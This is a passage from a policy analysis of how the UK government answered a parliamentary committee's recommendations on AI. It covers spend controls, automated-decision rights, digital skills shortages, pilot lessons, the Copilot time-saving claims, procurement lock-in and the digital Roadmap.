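### Controls on high-risk spending

The government also cited spending approval as a check on AI. Departments need central approval for digital spending above a threshold, and Munby said that officials now looked harder at proposals involving high-risk AI, such as tools that play a part in decisions. Recommendation 2b asked DSIT to explain how these tighter "spend controls" would support safe and ethical use.

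In its June 2025 reply, HM Treasury said that the Government Digital Service had changed its risk ratings to identify projects that use AI, and that reviewers now checked those above the threshold for compliance with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). These checks give departments seeking funding a practical reason to write an ATRS record, which the policy alone does not because it has no legal force.

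By December the government had marked recommendation 2b as implemented, with a completion date of October. Reviewers were asking targeted questions about high-risk projects and consulting AI specialists where necessary. The Ministry of Defence and the Home Office were already using a new AI Risk Management Framework, but the government had yet to publish it and was still revising its guidance for assessing new digital services. The committee had asked only for an explanation, so closing the recommendation was still defensible.

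The controls depend on cost and new spending, so they can miss some important tools. A cheap tool can affect many people, and the model in the white mail system is free to download. A tool already in use may also go unreviewed until its department needs more money for it.

### Challenging an automated decision

When Dixon asked how people could contest decisions, Munby pointed to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which has since become law. The Act covers significant decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. The organisation responsible must tell people about such a decision, let them put their case and contest the decision, and provide human review if they ask for it.

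Munby presented these provisions as a protection, but the Act also relaxed the law. The previous rules generally prohibited such decisions and gave people similar rights to challenge the exceptions. The Act permits most of these decisions if the safeguards are in place, and keeps tighter limits mainly for those that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

Big Brother Watch argued in Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* that limits based on the type of data leave people exposed. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm disproportionately flagged poor and ethnic minority families as fraud risks without processing any data in the sensitive category. Officials pursued thousands of families for money they did not owe. The example is strong because details such as income or address can stand in for ethnicity.

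The Public Law Project raised a more basic objection in *Ministers urged to amend Data Bill and make Government AI transparent*, where its chief executive, Shameem Ahmad, said that knowing how a public body makes automated decisions is "the first step in seeking redress". The Act requires organisations to provide that information only for decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but many government tools advise an official who makes the final decision. If an algorithm flags a claim and a caseworker stops the payments after a proper review, the claimant will probably have to rely on the ordinary benefits appeal and may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

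## Skills, pilots, purchasing and control over departments

Individual departments hire and pay most of the people who would repair old systems, write transparency records or buy AI tools. The committee doubted that the government could recruit enough of these people, and that DSIT could change how departments hire staff, share lessons and buy technology. DSIT came close to conceding the second point in May 2026, when it told the MPs that its digital arm did not control departments' hiring or pay.

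Seven of the committee's 13 recommendations deal with these problems.

| Recommendation | Date set in June 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3: explain how reforms will close the skills gap | March 2026 | DSIT reported completion in May; the chair wrote again in June |
| 4a: gather and share lessons from pilots | May 2026 | Outcome unclear |
| 4b: set out how to spread successful tools | May 2026 | Outcome unclear |
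| 5: explain the AI procurement framework | January 2026 | Date moved to September 2026; no sign of a published framework |
| 6a: support the Roadmap with a clear delivery plan | October 2025 | Roadmap came out in January 2026 without overall measures |
| 6b: consider digital progress reports in annual accounts | June 2026 | Date moved to December 2026; no sign of completion |
| 6c: consider placing senior digital officers in departments | June 2026 | Date moved to December 2026; no sign of completion |

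### The shortage of digital staff

In the National Audit Office's survey, 70% of government bodies said difficulty recruiting and keeping people with AI skills was a barrier. DSIT's review of digital government found that about half of the jobs advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. It also found that technical architects, who design how an organisation's computer systems fit together, earned 35% less than their private-sector counterparts, a gap of about £30,000 a year.

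Knott told the Public Accounts Committee that 5.4% of civil servants belonged to the digital and data profession, the civil service's term for its specialist technology staff. The target for 2025 was 6%, and he said the usual share in comparable private organisations was 8% to 12%. Specialist bodies such as the Met Office had as many as 15%, while the NHS and local councils had far fewer than central government. He was also unhappy with the mix of jobs, because departments outsourced the most technical work and employed too few engineers and data scientists. This mix may matter more for AI than the overall share, since a department without engineers will struggle to check what a supplier tells it.

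The committee had raised the skills gap in its 2021 and 2023 reports, and was sceptical that new reforms would work where earlier ones had failed. Some of the reforms were not very new. Little said that nearly all departments already used a special pay framework for digital staff, and admitted that it would never fully match private-sector pay.

Little and Munby thought that pay was not the main problem in recruitment. Little wanted more "tours of duty", in which specialists from companies spend a period in government and civil servants spend one in companies. DSIT had brought in over 100 people on secondment in its first year. Munby thought recruitment failed where experienced digital staff felt that policy officials ignored them, which is one reason for putting digital leaders on executive committees.

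Their argument is plausible for people who already want to work in government, but it barely covers people who were put off by the salary and never applied. Secondments bring in expertise only temporarily. In Little's view this was fine, but it leaves permanent jobs unfilled.

### A goal of 10%

Recommendation 3 asked DSIT and the Cabinet Office to write to the committee when the Roadmap came out, explaining how and by when the reforms would close the skills gap, and how the departments would monitor the reforms and report progress publicly. The Roadmap appeared in January 2026, but Mian did not send this explanation until 11 May.

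According to a summary by Beyond the Vote, he restated the government's 10% goal for 2030, up from about 5%, and applied it to digital, data and cyber staff together. A programme called TechTrack would train 2,000 apprentices by 2030, and 36 organisations had adopted the digital pay framework. A free training scheme had attracted 10,000 learners in three months, of whom at most 1,132 had earned a certificate. A week later, Mian reported the recommendation as complete.

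Clifton-Brown wrote again on 16 June, and Mian (2026) replied on 14 July. The headings in the reply suggest that the chair had found no coherent plan, no measures with baselines and no public reporting. Mian promised a workforce strategy by the third quarter of 2026/27, which ends in December, and pay reforms by the fourth. The pay reforms could arrive more than two years after the committee's hearing.

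He also admitted, "We do not have clear AI demand forecasts". The 10% goal is therefore not based on an estimate of how many AI specialists departments will need. It is a sensible starting point, in the middle of the private-sector range that Knott had quoted, but a department could reach 10% and still have the wrong mix of jobs.

The goal is also easier to meet than it looks, because it includes cyber security staff as well as the digital and data staff covered by the 5.4% figure, and because the share can rise when other people leave. Going from 5% to 10% would take twice as many specialists if the civil service stayed the same size, but only 80% more if it shrank by a tenth. Even so, the share would have to grow by about one percentage point a year, and Mian's figure of "approximately 5%" is no evidence that it had grown since January 2025.

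Mian listed other indicators, such as recruitment rates and the use of temporary staff, but he gave no baselines for them and did not say how slow progress would have to be before the government changed course. The committee had asked for monitoring that would allow swift action, but he offered only to "consider what further action is required".

### Who can make departments act

The committee was "seriously concerned" that DSIT lacked the leverage to change the rest of the public sector. Mian gave good reason for that concern in his May letter, quoted by Beyond the Vote, where he wrote that GDS "does not directly control departmental hiring decisions, workforce mix, or pay implementation".

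GDS can offer departments a pay scale, job descriptions and apprentices, but only a department can decide to replace its contractors with permanent staff. Mian acknowledged that headcount limits can stop a department from creating permanent posts even when it has the need and the money. He estimated that replacing temporary workers under the pay framework would save £105.5 million a year.

The committee had mostly worried about whether DSIT had enough power over departments. Mian's letter showed that DSIT also depended on the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, which help set limits on headcount, pay and spending. He wanted them to exempt some trainee programmes from headcount limits and, if necessary, strengthen the requirements on departments.

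The case against giving the centre much more control is reasonable. Munby argued that departments should lead most AI work because their needs differ, and that some should move faster than others. It would also be hard to hold permanent secretaries responsible for staff they had not chosen. These are good reasons to let departments choose their own tools, but less persuasive reasons to let them opt out of a common pay framework, since a shortage of engineers in one department often has the same causes as a shortage in another.

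GDS had some influence through its half-yearly Digital Business Reviews and the spend controls. Spend controls can stop a bad project, but they don't provide the skilled staff that departments need. HM Treasury's June 2025 reply also proposed a "dotted" reporting line, under which departments' digital chiefs would answer to the Government Chief Digital Officer as well as to their own bosses.

In recommendation 6c, the committee proposed that the Cabinet Office consider placing a senior GDS officer in every department and agency. According to Beyond the Vote, in May 2026 Mian moved the date for this from June to December and described plans for a Commercial IT Directors Group. The group could spread knowledge of purchasing, but it would not put a senior GDS officer in each department.

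DSIT's merger with the business department came a week after Mian's July letter, and Civil Service World reported that "digital" would return to the culture department, DCMS. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) listed a OneGov Delivery Agency among the changes at the centre of government. In October the government had still not explained who would lead digital reform, and it did not engage with another committee's call for a chief digital officer at full permanent secretary level, according to UK Parliament. The government's best answer to the committee in 2025, that one department was now clearly in charge, no longer holds.

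### Learning from pilots

The Public Accounts Committee feared that, without a system for sharing the lessons of AI pilots, departments would repeat each other's experiments, which is especially wasteful when skilled staff are scarce. Knott told the MPs about published guidance and case studies, a network of about 1,000 AI practitioners, and a policy of building tools in the open so that others could reuse the work. DSIT was also trying out an online AI Knowledge Hub. These measures help officials who look for advice, but they depend on teams choosing to share what went wrong.

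Charters raised A-cubed, a DWP pilot meant to help staff steer jobseekers into work. DWP scrapped it, although it had celebrated successful tests of several generative AI "proofs of concept", or early trials of whether an idea works, in its annual report. Charters asked whether there was too much early hype.

Munby said it was wrong to treat every closed pilot as a failure, because "if all of our pilots were scaled, they were not pilots". She wanted fewer, larger projects, and conceded that officials sometimes used AI for its own sake.

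Munby was right about stopping pilots. But a stopped pilot is worth the money only if other teams find out why it stopped, and she said she did not know the exact details of A-cubed. A permanent secretary cannot follow every trial in another department, but Munby ran the department responsible for spreading AI across government, and A-cubed was prominent enough for an MP to ask her about it.

Recommendation 4a asked DSIT to set up a proper system for gathering and sharing these lessons. In its June 2025 reply, HM Treasury promised that DSIT would evaluate the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a group of pilots that included tools bought from companies and others built in government. Officials would identify the conditions that helped a tool spread and describe them in guides and case studies.

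For 4b, on spreading successful tools, DSIT was developing a plan to assess each department's readiness and identify components that several departments could share. It also wanted to remove common obstacles in purchasing, recruitment and data rules, and to agree with the Treasury on a consistent way to measure impact. Munby had given the MPs the example of chatbots that help call-centre staff find answers. Several public bodies were testing them, and officials had to work out whether one shared product could serve them all.

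The government set May 2026 as the date for both recommendations. Mian's update that month changed several other dates but apparently not this one, and it is unclear whether the promised system was working by then. DSIT had already closed some of its AI pilots to concentrate on replacing old systems, so it had new lessons to record.

### The 26 minutes

Ministers have often said that AI can save each civil servant 26 minutes a day. The figure comes from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. According to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament (2025), the Government Digital Service (GDS) ran the trial with 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations from September to December 2024. GDS reported the results in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The minister Kanishka Narayan was still quoting the figure in December 2025, in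 an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

Clifton-Brown challenged the figure for time saved in a letter to Little on 5 March 2026 (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026). He called it "curiously specific" and presumed that participants had estimated their own savings, which might differ from the time they actually saved. He asked which tasks GDS had analysed, whether it had left any groups out, and how the minutes saved would benefit the public sector. He also asked whether these benefits would outweigh the cost of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security. DSIT replied on 23 March, the deadline he had set (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from Permanent Secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026).

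Trials by two departments help to test his objections. DWP surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without it, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Having a comparison group makes researchers less likely to credit Copilot with differences that have other causes, so DWP's lower figure is probably the better guide, at least for its own staff. But it was also based on self-reports, and fewer than half of the 3,549 staff in the trial answered the users' survey.

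The Department for Business and Trade ran a Copilot trial with 1,000 staff. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported that most users saved time, especially on writing, but that some tasks took longer with Copilot and the evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. A small trial could easily miss a real gain. But Little had defined productivity at the hearing as freeing up resources and using them for more valuable work, and these trials offer much better evidence that Copilot frees up time than that staff put it to more valuable use.

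In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised optimistic projections, including a supposed £45 billion a year in productivity savings from digitisation, for damaging the government's credibility and demoralising civil servants. Clifton-Brown linked the problem to skills, saying that staff would not become "magically more productive" just because the government bought AI platforms for them, as quoted in City AM's *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as digital gap widens*.

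### Buying AI from a few large companies

Technology suppliers, charities and academics told the committee that a small number of companies dominated the AI market and could stifle competition. They also worried about lock-in, where a customer finds it too expensive or disruptive to leave a supplier. Suppliers had been merging and moving from one-off sales to subscriptions, according to DSIT's review.

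Little pointed out that small and medium-sized firms had won 42% of business through G-Cloud, a government framework for buying cloud services, in 2023–24. She also cited a recent agreement with Microsoft that gave the whole public sector discounts on its products, and called it "quite groundbreaking". The agreement reasonably answers the complaint that the government wastes its buying power, but it does not do much to address concerns about competition. It may also make lock-in worse, since cheaper Microsoft products give public bodies another reason to organise their work around them.

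Good purchasing also takes skilled people. Munby explained that buying cloud services well requires technical staff long after the contract is signed, to keep adjusting the order as needs change. In June 2025 the committee found that only 15 of the 6,000 people in the government's commercial network managed technology suppliers full time. Markson (2025), in *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues*, puts purchases from these suppliers at around £14 billion a year.

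Recommendation 5 asked DSIT to explain how its planned AI procurement framework would give small suppliers a chance, get value for money and provide buyers with the right skills. In May 2026 Mian moved the date from January to September, citing reorganisations of the government's commercial teams. According to Beyond the Vote, he reported that an existing purchasing system for AI now gave access to 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized. These suppliers can compete for contracts, but the largest companies could still win most of the money.

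There was no sign of the framework by early December. UK Parliament reported that the government agreed in October to develop a strategy to end lock-in, so it was still working on one of the main problems the framework was supposed to address. A national programme for buying cloud services could cover £10 billion to £40 billion of contracts over ten years. The government has delayed it from December 2025 to April 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). The delay leaves time to write better rules before public bodies commit to suppliers for years.

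### The Roadmap as published

In recommendation 6a, the committee asked DSIT to support the Roadmap with clear responsibilities, delivery dates and measures of progress and spending. HM Treasury replied that named senior officials in GDS would lead the work and that DSIT would set measures for the Blueprint's five intended outcomes.

The Roadmap came out three months after its target date. In his March 2026 letter, Clifton-Brown called it "short on detail" about how and when its projects would produce the expected productivity gains. In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee similarly found that the government had a vision but no clear plan to deliver it.

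DSIT started publishing quarterly progress reports. GDS built a Digital Performance Framework to compare departments, but Mian wrote in July that GDS would publish detailed results only when the data was consistent enough. His caution is understandable, because departments could look worse in a misleading league table for keeping better records. But until the results are public, MPs cannot easily see which departments are falling behind.

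Recommendation 6b offered another way to get this information. At the hearing, Clifton-Brown had suggested that every organisation report on its digital and AI progress in its annual report and accounts, and Munby replied, "Hear, hear." This modest change would put the information in a document MPs already use to question permanent secretaries. DSIT and the Cabinet Office were still working on the guidance in May 2026, when Mian postponed it from June to December. There was no sign of the guidance by the start of December.
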